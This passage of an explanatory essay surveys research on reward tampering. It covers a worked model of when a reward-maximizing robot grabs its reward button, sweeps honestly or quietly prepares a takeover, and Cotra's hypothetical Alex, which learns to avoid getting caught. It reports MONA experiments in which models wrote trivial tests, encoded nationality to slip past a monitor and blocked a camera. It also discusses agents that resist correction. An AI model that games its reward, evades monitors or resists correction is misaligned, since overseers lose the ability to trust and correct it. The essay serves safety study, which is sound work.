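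The Snake experiment was simpler because the drug just gave more reward. On an 8 × 8 grid, a normal seed gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one cell longer. A "drug" fruit gave k times that reward but made the snake u cells longer, which makes a fatal collision more likely. The agents used tabular Q-learning, a model-free method that stores an estimated value for each action in each state. Behzadan and colleagues compared a drug that gave no reward and did no harm with two that gave more reward than a seed, one with k = 1.5 and u = 4 and the other with k = 6 and u = 8. With either of the rewarding drugs, the agents scored lower and ate slightly more drugs than seeds.

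This is weak evidence of addiction. The difference between drugs and seeds was not significant, and a snake that grows by four or eight cells at a time faces a harder game whether or not it is addicted. The paper's theory guarantees addiction if (k − 1)/γ exceeds 60, the most seeds the snake could still eat. With k = 6 and γ = 0.9, the result is only 5.6, although the paper describes this setting as meeting the condition.

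*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) provides a much better test. An agent in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of up to 1. It also had three internal needs, for new views, grasping objects and opening doors, which each started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent's total drive was the sum of their squares, initially 0.75, and any fall in it counted as reward. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so they can never exceed 0.75.

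Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it repeatedly and ignoring the door can earn at most 0.75 per episode. On each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by using it once or twice and also reaching the goal. In an exact planning calculation on a smaller grid, the best plan was also to use the action once or twice, then go to the goal.

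PPO didn't learn to do this. It learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs when the reset action was available, compared with 71 of 80 when it wasn't. In a second task, it succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and all 20 without it. The internal reward was not harmful in itself. In one setting, agents succeeded in 11 of 20 runs with only the task reward, in all 20 when the internal reward was added, and in 1 of 20 when they could also reset their needs.

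The agents reached the goal by chance at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, usually early in training, so lack of discovery doesn't explain the failure. Metoyer also cautions against saying that PPO learned to tamper. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and where needs grew slowly they pressed the reset less often than a random agent would. Metoyer's untested explanation is that nearly random behaviour already collected most of the 0.75, and that these frequent small rewards drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The study covers only two simple tasks and one learning algorithm, but it is a clear case of a model-free learner failing at a task that an agent able to plan would have done.

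A small penalty for each button press changed how often PPO learned the task. It learned the task in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. The penalty made the reset less rewarding but no harder to find, whereas a locked drawer makes the button hard to find by accident.

Whether an agent needs to plan to hijack its reward therefore depends on how well the designers protect the reward channel. If the reward button is lying on the corridor floor, a sweeping robot that predicts nothing can press it by chance and learn to keep pressing it until someone takes it away. If the overseer locks the button in a drawer and watches the drawer, that robot will probably go on sweeping, and the main risk is a robot that can work out where she keeps the key.

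## Reward now against control later

Suppose the robot values only reward and knows where the overseer keeps the key to the drawer that holds the reward button. It can open the drawer tonight and press the button until she comes in, or it can wait until it can stop her from taking the button back. It might also decide that neither is worth the risk and keep sweeping. Which option is best for the robot depends mainly on its discount factor.

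### Grab, work or prepare

The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. A pure reward maximizer chooses among three options:

- *Honest work* pays 0.6 per step forever.
- *A clumsy grab* pays 1 per step. After each step there is a 50% chance that the overseer notices and shuts the robot down, and then it gets nothing more.
- *Preparation* pays 0.5 per step for 20 steps, a little less than honest work, because the robot spends some of its time copying the key and learning the overseer's habits. The takeover then succeeds with probability 0.9 and pays 1 per step forever, or it fails and pays nothing.

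Honest work is a constant reward, so its return is

H = 0.6/(1 − γ)

The robot gets the second step of the grab only if nobody noticed the first, so that step counts for 0.5γ, the third for (0.5γ)², and so on:

G = 1 + 0.5γ + (0.5γ)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.5γ)

For preparation, the first 20 steps are worth 0.5(1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ), and everything after them is worth 0.9γ²⁰/(1 − γ). Together they come to

P = (0.5 + 0.4γ²⁰)/(1 − γ)

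The grab beats honest work when 1 − γ is greater than 0.6(1 − 0.5γ), or when γ is below 4/7 (about 0.571). Preparation beats honest work when 0.5 + 0.4γ²⁰ is greater than 0.6, which requires γ²⁰ to exceed 0.25 and γ to exceed 0.933. The robot therefore grabs at once when γ is below 0.571, works honestly when γ is between 0.571 and 0.933, and prepares a takeover when γ is above 0.933.

| γ | Honest work (H) | Clumsy grab (G) | Preparation (P) | Best choice |
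|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.33 | 1.0 | grab |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.67 | 2.52 | work |
| 0.99 | 60 | 1.98 | 82.7 | prepare |

Raising the discount factor γ, which makes the robot more patient, first improves its behavior and then worsens it. At γ = 0.99, the grab is worth about two presses, a thirtieth of what honest work brings, so the overseer would never catch the robot reaching into the drawer. But preparation is worth over a third more than honest work, and during preparation the overseer can see only that the robot earns 0.1 less per step than it could.

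The thresholds depend on the numbers, and some changes remove a range altogether:

| Change to the model | Grab | Work honestly | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.571 | 0.571 to 0.933 | above 0.933 |
| Preparation takes 200 steps | below 0.571 | 0.571 to 0.993 | above 0.993 |
| Takeover succeeds with probability 0.7 | below 0.571 | 0.571 to 0.966 | above 0.966 |
| Takeover succeeds with probability 0.6 or less | below 0.571 | above 0.571 | never |
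| Honest work pays 0.9 | below 0.182 | above 0.182 | never |
| Chance of detection is 10% per step | below 0.870 | 0.870 to 0.933 | above 0.933 |
| Detection only puts the robot back to honest work | below 0.949 | never | above 0.949 |

A second lock and a daily inspection might lengthen the preparation to 200 steps, and then even a robot with γ = 0.99 does better by sweeping. A discount factor means little unless the length of a step is also known. If the designers divide each step into ten shorter ones and change nothing in the building, the original 20-step preparation also takes 200 steps, and the threshold rises to 0.993.

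The probability of success has to exceed 0.6 because honest work gives a certain reward of 0.6. At γ = 0.99 the robot needs at least a 62% chance, since success also has to make up for the lower reward during preparation. A risk-averse robot would need a higher chance. The research group Forethought has discussed making AIs risk-averse by giving them diminishing marginal utility, so that each extra unit of reward matters less to them than the one before. If the robot valued the square root of its return, it would need a 73% chance. It would still go ahead at 90%, which fits Forethought's concession that the approach won't hold back an AI almost certain to succeed.

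A high enough reward for honest work removes the incentive for a takeover even when the takeover is certain to succeed. *The Case for Satiating Cheaply Satisfied AI Preferences* similarly proposes that developers satisfy an AI's desires that are easy to satisfy, including a desire for reward. In the model, a reward of 0.9 for honest work leaves nothing to gain from a takeover that succeeds nine times in ten. But the overseer then has only a tenth of the reward scale left to reward better sweeping.

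The last row of the table assumes a lenient overseer who, if she catches the robot, takes the button back for good but lets it keep working. Grabbing the button is then worth 0.4/(1 − 0.5γ) more than honest work. This difference is positive at every γ, so honest work is never the best choice. The lenient overseer's response is closer to what happens when a developer finds a program exploiting a bug, fixes the bug and continues training.

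Episodes have a similar effect. Suppose the robot counts every reward in tonight's shift equally and none from tomorrow. It always grabs on the last step, because nothing that happens afterwards counts. Its best plan is to sweep until the last step and then grab if the shift has fewer than 28 steps, and to prepare if it has more.

A robot that is too impatient to start a takeover can still finish one that is partly done. At γ = 0.9, it won't begin 20 steps of preparation. But if its ordinary work happens to complete the first seven (say the overseer sends it to clean her desk and leaves the key out), only 13 remain, and finishing is then worth slightly more than sweeping.

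### An agent that expects correction

In 2022, Cold Takes published Ajeya Cotra's *Appendices* to her essay on how AI systems might take over. The *Appendices* make the argument about waiting, but without numbers. Cotra's example is Alex, a hypothetical system that a fictional company, Magma, trains on many kinds of tasks using human feedback and automated rewards. Alex's rewards pass through Magma's servers, which probably have security holes. Alex might edit the log of its actions before human raters read it, change the rating website so that it records a thumbs-down as a thumbs-up, or bribe an employee.

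Cotra is unsure how often Alex would tamper with its reward. People would find tampering more alarming than flattery, and if they discovered it later, they could replace the old reward with a large negative one or retrain Alex. Alex would understand this, but may tamper anyway if it cares about short-term reward. If it cares about something longer-term, it may hold back. Cotra adds that opportunities to tamper may be rare, and that manipulating the raters in ordinary ways may be easier. Alex could therefore pass up a chance to tamper without being honest.

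Magma could respond to a theft by going back and changing the reward. Cotra expects this to teach Alex to avoid such acts only where people might plausibly correct the reward later, which is a narrower lesson than its developers want. Alex would still maximize reward, but it would aim for the number that remained on record after all the revisions. Steven Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that a negative reward for stealing looks the same to the learner as a negative reward for getting caught stealing, and he expects the learner to end up motivated to avoid getting caught. *The Case for Satiating Cheaply Satisfied AI Preferences* describes the process in Cotra's story as a ratchet, driven by developers who punish the misbehaviour they happen to catch.

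Magma could also stage fake opportunities and punish Alex for taking them. Cotra thinks this would deter some thefts, including a few that Alex could have got away with, because Alex couldn't always tell a trap from a real opening. But if Alex discovers a hardware flaw that, as far as it can tell, no human understands, it can conclude that nobody staged the opportunity. In the model, the chance of detection then falls towards zero. With a 1% chance of detection per step, the grab beats honest work at any γ up to 0.985.

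This argument is about an imagined system and assumes that training makes Alex want reward. Cotra also describes how trying a theft even once, as an experiment, could weaken Alex's restraint. The reward would arrive immediately and strengthen whatever led to the attempt. Any punishment would come later, and she doubts that it would always undo the change.

### Shortening the horizon

If patience makes a secure takeover attractive, one remedy is not to build patient agents. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments could perhaps outlaw AI agents that operate around people and use a lot of computing power to plan far ahead. They also note that few organizations are trying to build advanced agents of this kind, so it might be possible to persuade them to do something safer.

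Such a ban correctly targets the range in which the robot prepares. It would still allow the impatient robot that grabs the button at once, but that robot acts in front of someone who can take out its battery. The limit is hard to set because the upper threshold depends on how long the robot must prepare. It was 0.933 with 20 steps of preparation and 0.993 with 200, so a regulator would need to know both an agent's discount factor and how well people had guarded the button to tell whether the agent was safe.

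Making an agent ignore all reward after the next step (γ = 0) would also limit what it can do. A robot with this setting never drives to the dirty kitchen or returns to its dock to charge, because neither action earns reward on the next step. To be useful, such a myopic agent needs some other source of foresight. Cohen and colleagues include myopia among the approaches they have concerns about.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that the foresight should come from the overseer. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the group works at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action a that maximizes

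r(s, a) + γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the return it can expect from the next state. MONA drops the second term and replaces it with an approval score:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

The approval A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She might give it herself, or train a program to predict what she would give. It must not depend on what happens after the action. If the robot sets off for the kitchen, it gets approval at once because the trip looks sensible, and the later reward for a clean kitchen does not add to that approval.

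The change to the algorithm is small. The agent completes its episodes as usual. The developers then split each episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run an ordinary learning update that treats each step as its own episode, so high rewards later on never reinforce an earlier action.

Farquhar and colleagues show how this affects incentives with a diagram in which arrows run from each action to its effects. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that the action is trained on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, paths lead through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, these paths stop at the current step. The agent may know how to set up a theft for tomorrow, but training gives it no incentive to do so, because tomorrow's reward doesn't count towards today's action.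 It still has an incentive to influence today's approval, for example by making the overseer believe that an action will turn out well.

In the three-option model, MONA would set γ to 0, which discourages the preparation but not the grab. The grab gives a reward of 1 and sweeping gives 0.6, so the overseer has to recognize the grab and mark it down by more than 0.4. She doesn't have to recognize the preparation as part of a planned theft, because each step of it gives 0.1 less than sweeping. The robot avoids those steps unless her approval of them exceeds her approval of sweeping by more than 0.1.

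### Easy tests, loan files and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in each. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had only two steps per episode.

In the first environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. Since the model, Gemini, could already program well, it was prompted to act as a bad programmer so that it had something to learn.

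After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated openly. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more training reward than MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The length penalty probably made the cheating stronger, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because returning the input takes fewer characters than sorting it.

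The second environment was about hiding information from a monitor. The model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that Welsh applicants always deserved a loan and English applicants never did, while cash flow gave the right answer only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

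The ordinarily trained model exceeded this limit without setting off the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. One summary presented it as a good sign that a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", the new summary warned about how little money was left over. Changing nationalities in this way greatly reduced the ordinarily trained model's score but hardly affected that of the MONA model, which had stayed near the 0.4 limit.

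The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to wireheading. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid can push two boxes into a hole in one corner. It gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends as soon as a camera facing along the bottom row detects a box going in. But the agent can first block the camera's view with a box, much as the cleaning robot could put a photograph over its lens, and then push both boxes into the hole for twice the reward.

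Here Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized, from one (MONA) to the whole episode. For approval, they used the value function of a policy that pushes in one box and stops, and added random noise to imitate a poor overseer. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did what the designers wanted, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizons.

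The pattern resembles the three ranges in the model, except that the shortest horizons led to failure rather than theft, because no theft in this grid takes only one step. A further experiment with four partly transparent boxes supports the point about longer preparation. The agent needed one, two or three of the boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without learning to block the camera.

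These results came from exact calculation on a small grid, but the contrast held when the group trained neural networks with PPO. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, later extracted the final rates from the released data. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that ordinary PPO ended up hacking in 91.5% of cases and behaving as intended in 7.7%, while MONA hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

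MONA can work even when agents discover the trick. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. In the programming task, the MONA models tried the cheating strategies during training but didn't adopt them.

### What it costs

An agent trained with MONA will almost always collect less measured reward than one trained to maximize the total. Whether this is a loss depends on how good the measure is. In the programming task, the MONA agent collected less reward but wrote better programs. In a game with exact rules, however, training with MONA might produce a less skilled player.

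Farquhar and colleagues use the example of the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match win over the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move turned out to be brilliant, but it looked like a mistake to experts. An overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance, so MONA would have had trouble teaching it. Daniel Filan, who interviewed co-author David Lindner on the podcast AXRP, wasn't convinced. Lee thought about the move for a long time, and the commentators found it unusual but not foolish, so a panel of experts might have approved it. Filan thinks certain openings are better examples, because they look bad until someone plays them ten moves forward.

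In theory, if the approval is the value function of the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. If it is the value function of a human expert, the agent does at least as well as the expert, which is a stronger guarantee than perfect imitation gives. How much better it would do is unclear. Lindner is optimistic because he finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to come up with one. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it surpassed the amateur, a small experiment that would help measure how much performance MONA gives up.

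Designers also have to choose the length of a step. Lindner would make it as long as possible, provided that within one step the agent can't do catastrophic harm or set up something people couldn't undo. Longer steps give the agent more room to find good strategies, but also more room for hacks that fit inside a single step.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on then-current systems, because developers could probably still notice reward hacking and patch it, but they warned that this would become harder. Suppose developers train an agent to make money, it starts sending out malicious code, and they add a scanner that penalizes the code. Ordinary training might then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would bring no extra approval, even if the overseer had never thought of that trick.

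Their judgment about current systems may already be out of date. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks. Rogero writes that the evidence on whether more capable models hack more often is mixed, but that they hack in more sophisticated ways.

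### What it leaves open

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that checks for each test input and returns the expected answer. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, though more often under ordinary training, and that the length penalty limited it. Flattering the user is another single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, and they recommend combining MONA with better ways of judging single actions.

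Filan also questioned the result in the programming task. A trivial test is still correct, so if the rater looks only at correctness, MONA gives the model no reason to prefer or avoid it. Lindner agreed that the rater probably favoured thorough tests a little, despite its instructions, and that the model wasn't inclined to write trivial ones to begin with. The group hadn't run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. Lindner considers the imperfect rater realistic, since a human would also find ten identical tests odd. That seems fair, but the result then depends on the first move of a hack looking at least slightly worse than honest work. The safeguard would fail if an agent were skilled enough to make that move look equally good.

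The overseer's approval can itself reward a bad plan. Richard Ngo raised this problem in 2020, and Filan restated it with the example of an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well, and approves. She doesn't notice that it will sell because it is effective propaganda. Her approval in effect gives the AI a future reward now, and myopic training will strengthen whatever earned it.

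Filan pointed out that the danger is greatest when the overseer knows a moderate amount, enough to predict that a plan will succeed but not how. If she can't see that it will succeed, she has no reason to approve it, and if she sees exactly how, she will reject it. Lindner thought this combination unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, but he accepted that a prediction market could produce it. Traders who spotted the coded nationality in a loan summary would correctly predict a high score, but the overseer couldn't tell why from the price. Filan's other example was an agent that hands the job to a company or a computer program. The overseer can be confident that the job will get done but have no idea how.

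In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the usual approval with one based on the result when a separate, fixed model made the decision from the summary. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed model, and nationality affected the decisions again. Approval based on outcomes brings back part of what myopic training was meant to remove. In the extreme case, where the overseer plays out the whole episode and passes the final reward back to the first step, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

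MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't carry out a hack that takes many steps. The first steps might look good for unrelated reasons. For example, the overseer might send the robot to the desk herself, leaving it close enough to finish the hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. An agent might also pick up a goal from another part of its training and pursue it over many steps, even though MONA never rewarded it for doing so.

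In all these experiments, the approval came either from a language model or from an exact calculation that no real overseer could make. Heath tried replacing the exact calculation in Camera Dropbox with something an overseer could learn from examples. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of the hack, and the difference between the two was the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

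This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might teach the agent to push one box into the hole or to block the camera.

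## Whether a plan is judged by present or future goals

A robot clever enough to find a way to tamper with its reward may also be clever enough to see a reason not to. Suppose its reward comes from a program on its own computer that scores how clean the floors are, and it has found a way to rewrite the program to return 1 at every step. It can foresee that it would then stop sweeping and the floors would become filthy. To decide whether it wants that future, it has to score it, and it could use either its current program or the rewritten one.

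Suppose honest work scores 0.6 per step and filthy floors score 0. At γ = 0.99, honest work is worth 60. Under the new program, the future after the rewrite is worth 100, so a robot that judges by that program should go ahead with the rewrite. Under the present program, the same future is worth 0, so a robot that judges by the present program should keep sweeping. The two robots make identical predictions and are equally patient. More patience only strengthens the preference each already has, because the rewrite gains 0.4/(1 − γ) under the new program and loses 0.6/(1 − γ) under the present one.

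### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work through this choice in a small grid world. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, where the designers want only diamonds. Its reward at each step is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each θ is either +1 or −1. By mistake, the agent starts with a function that rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. A user stands on one of the tiles and corrects both numbers if the agent passes. The agent can also flip either number itself by stepping on another tile. The formula gives these scores for one rock, one diamond, or both:

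| In the goal area | Original function (rocks +1, diamonds −1) | Corrected function (rocks −1, diamonds +1) | Tampered function (both +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A standard reinforcement-learning agent maximizes the reward it will receive. It sets both numbers to +1 and pushes in everything it can, so one rock and one diamond earn it 2 per step. But the original function scores that outcome at 0, because the diamond cancels the rock. An agent that plans with the original function would rather have the rock alone, so it has no reason to change the numbers.

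Everitt and colleagues call this way of planning *current-reward-function optimization*. At step k, the standard agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

while the current-reward-function agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Both sums run over all the steps after k. Sₜ is the state at step t, and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that step. The agent's next action can change later functions, but not Θₖ, which was already in place when the agent chose the action. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that may rewrite any part of themselves once they prove that the rewrite is beneficial.

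If the user corrects the reward function halfway through, the agent might push rocks in and later push them out again to make room for diamonds. The new objective doesn't determine whether the agent allows for such reversals when it plans or ignores them.

An agent that allows for changes to its reward function predicts that if it passes the user, it will start collecting diamonds, which its current reward function scores at −1. It therefore walks around the user and collects rocks, which isn't wireheading but isn't what the designers wanted either.

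An agent that ignores reversals plans as if its present reward function would choose all its later actions. It expects to collect rocks whether or not it passes the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The user then corrects it, and it collects diamonds as intended. The designers can correct this agent because it wrongly predicts its own later actions. However, it also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents.

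Everitt and colleagues suggest that some familiar algorithms may already belong to one type or the other. Q-learning updates its estimates as if it will always take the action with the highest estimated value next, so it may naturally ignore changes to its later behaviour. Some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions it actually takes, may naturally take those changes into account.

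These conclusions depend on assumptions about the reward function. If other agents can read an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, an agent that allows for reversals might make the change just to see that reaction.

### A chess program with a bug

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) had already proved similar results for agents that can rewrite themselves at any time. In their example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface also lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

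If the agent judges each future step by the function it will have at that step, typing the command is optimal because it gives a value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call such an agent *hedonistic*. A *realistic* agent judges each future step by its present function and correctly predicts how it would behave after the change. It would play worse chess, so it doesn't type the command.

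The proof for the realistic agent starts with an agent that has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would do worse, by the original function, in at least one situation that might arise. Because the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, this successor has a lower expected value than the agent's existing policy, so the agent never chooses it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, since they define performance by the same function that the agent maximizes.

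They also describe an *ignorant* agent, which uses its present function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now. This agent expects that rewriting itself won't change the value of a plan, so it may damage itself by accident. An agent that can't predict how a change would affect its later behaviour has no reason to avoid it, even if it cares about the right thing. The theorem for the realistic agent assumes that the agent already knows the effect of every possible change to itself, which a real system would have to learn.

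### Too simple or too clever

In an online essay, Tomasik (2014) makes the argument without mathematics. A simple reinforcement learner, he writes, is too dumb to work out how to fake its reward. It may do so by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever, but then it gets stuck and achieves little. A more sophisticated agent has goals in the outside world and can predict that faking its reward would stop it from achieving them. Tomasik thinks the difference is whether the agent evaluates its utility before or after it acts. If it does so after, it can choose an action that rewrites the evaluation.

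This argument leaves out an intelligent agent whose goal is reward. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent plans as well as any agent could, and it uses the delusion box. Tomasik's sophisticated agents refuse to wirehead because he has given them goals about the world, and intelligence only helps them predict how wireheading would affect those goals. He calls the argument speculative and says he has heard of real AIs that wireheaded themselves.

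Alex Turner applies the argument to goals that an agent learned in training. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he describes a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever the AI puts trash in a can. Suppose the AI has learned the goal of putting trash away. It can predict that pressing the button itself would reinforce button-pressing and might make it lose that goal. That outcome is bad by its present goal, so the AI doesn't press the button. Turner expects the same reasoning to hold for most goals an AI might learn.

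In Turner's version, the AI's goal could change gradually through further learning, whereas the chess agent would have replaced its goal in one step. A single press might change the AI only slightly, so it has to foresee where a long series of presses would lead. If the developers have stopped training it, pressing the button no longer changes its goals, so the AI loses this reason to refuse. It also has no reason to press the button unless it wants the reward itself.

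Turner also accepts that an AI might press the button early in training, before it can predict the consequences, and learn to press it again. He recommends keeping the button out of reach until the AI can predict them. This is sensible, because model-free learners easily pick up a hack that takes one action.

Some philosophers deny that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the necessary means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This is a fair objection to the claim that rationality alone forbids the change. The objection is weaker for an agent whose present goal is that the floors be clean next week. Giving up that goal today makes clean floors next week less likely, and the agent can see this before it gives up anything.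 The current-reward-function objective stipulates that the agent evaluates later steps by its present goal. An agent that cares only about the next step has no such reason to protect its goals.

### Declining heroin

The usual comparison is with people who turn down heroin. Most people know that it feels very good but don't want to try it, and one explanation is that they can foresee becoming someone who cares about little else. Hibbard gives this reason for avoiding methamphetamine. His model of the world predicts that addiction would change his motives and he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. Because he values them now, he counts that change as a bad outcome.

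However, addiction also tends to bring withdrawal, illness and poverty. A far-sighted person who cared only about pleasure might turn down heroin for those reasons alone. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people judge the future by their present values. Some people take the drug despite knowing the risks, so foresight isn't always enough to prevent it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick's *experience machine* is a better test because the pleasure has no such drawback. The machine gives its users the most pleasant delusions possible, but makes them useless to the real world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine, but an agent with a goal about the world would not. Tomasik imagines a version that would convince people their families were perfectly happy. He thinks they would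 still refuse to enter, because their real children and friends would have to do without them.

### Resisting correction

An agent that protects its goals from the reward button has the same reason to protect them from its designers. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that the AI would probably want control of the button after all, to make sure nobody used it to change its values. That would be reward tampering but not wireheading, because the AI would not be doing it for the reward.

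Everitt, Filan and colleagues list related problems with realistic agents. If the designers got the original goal wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they intended the goal to improve as the agent learned more, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also switch off its exploration, since exploring usually lowers utility in the short run.

An agent that ignores reversals avoids the first problem, but it can't prepare for a correction it doesn't expect to matter. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider agents that treat what the user tells them as evidence about a fixed goal they can't observe. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows the user is trustworthy. It has no reason to corrupt the evidence, because doing so wouldn't change the goal it is trying to discover. But it might interrogate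 the user by force to learn more. It might also ignore a valid correction if its designers poorly specified how the user's instructions relate to what the user wants.

The same choice arises when an AI can change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them all the time if he became a believer. He rates the first one the AI shows him at −100 and each one after that at +100. If the AI scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, its best plan is to convert him whenever it has more than two steps left.

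If the AI always uses Bob's initial preferences instead, it leaves him alone. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI meets him, it will keep feeding them to him forever, which Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. They compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many situations. Judging by present goals removes one incentive to manipulate, but it preserves whatever was wrong with those goals at the start.

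### Fooling the camera

An agent can tamper with its observations without changing its reward function, as a robot would by taping a photograph over its lens. Everitt and colleagues show this with another version of the grid world, in which the agent sees only four tiles at a time and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. By visiting a certain tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view. To get the highest reward, it fills all four visible tiles with fakes and then goes to the goal area. Current-reward-function optimization doesn't prevent this, because the current reward function evaluates images and gives the faked image the highest reward.

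Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent should score what it believes about the world instead of what it observes. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the state of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here h is the agent's history of actions and observations, q is the model it has learned, and z is a possible history of the things the model describes, such as where the dirt has been. The sum runs over every such z, weighted by its probability. If the robot tapes a photograph over its lens, its history includes the taping, so the model still represents the floor as dirty.

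Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. When they are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and infers from this that they are content. He can watch a film without being misled because he knows it is make-believe.

He works through two small examples. In one, a switch that the agent can observe keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next setting. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. It can also overwrite its own observations, but it keeps watching because it would otherwise lose track of the switch and average only 0.5.

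Hibbard acknowledges that these are examples, not a general proof. In a completely predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation, so it would lose this reason to keep its sensors working. The designers also have to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. If they write "John Smith is healthy", the agent must find matches in its model for both John Smith and his health. If nothing matches, it fails or keeps searching.

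Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence that the floor is clean as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old model would then reward the opposite of what the designers wanted. An agent that foresaw this could have a reason to keep its old model, even if the new one made better predictions.

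Everitt and Hutter try to avoid writing the goal by hand by having the agent learn it from rewards. The agent may only take an action if the reward it expects to see afterwards matches the reward implied by its beliefs about the goal. Suppose a chess agent doesn't know which positions count as wins, but is certain that a rigged sensor will report a win. The reward it expects from the sensor doesn't match the reward its beliefs imply, so it may not rig the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this rule maximizes its best estimate of the true goal, not the reward signal. However, they leave open how to give the agent initial beliefs that satisfy the conditions of the proof.

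### When the present goal is reward

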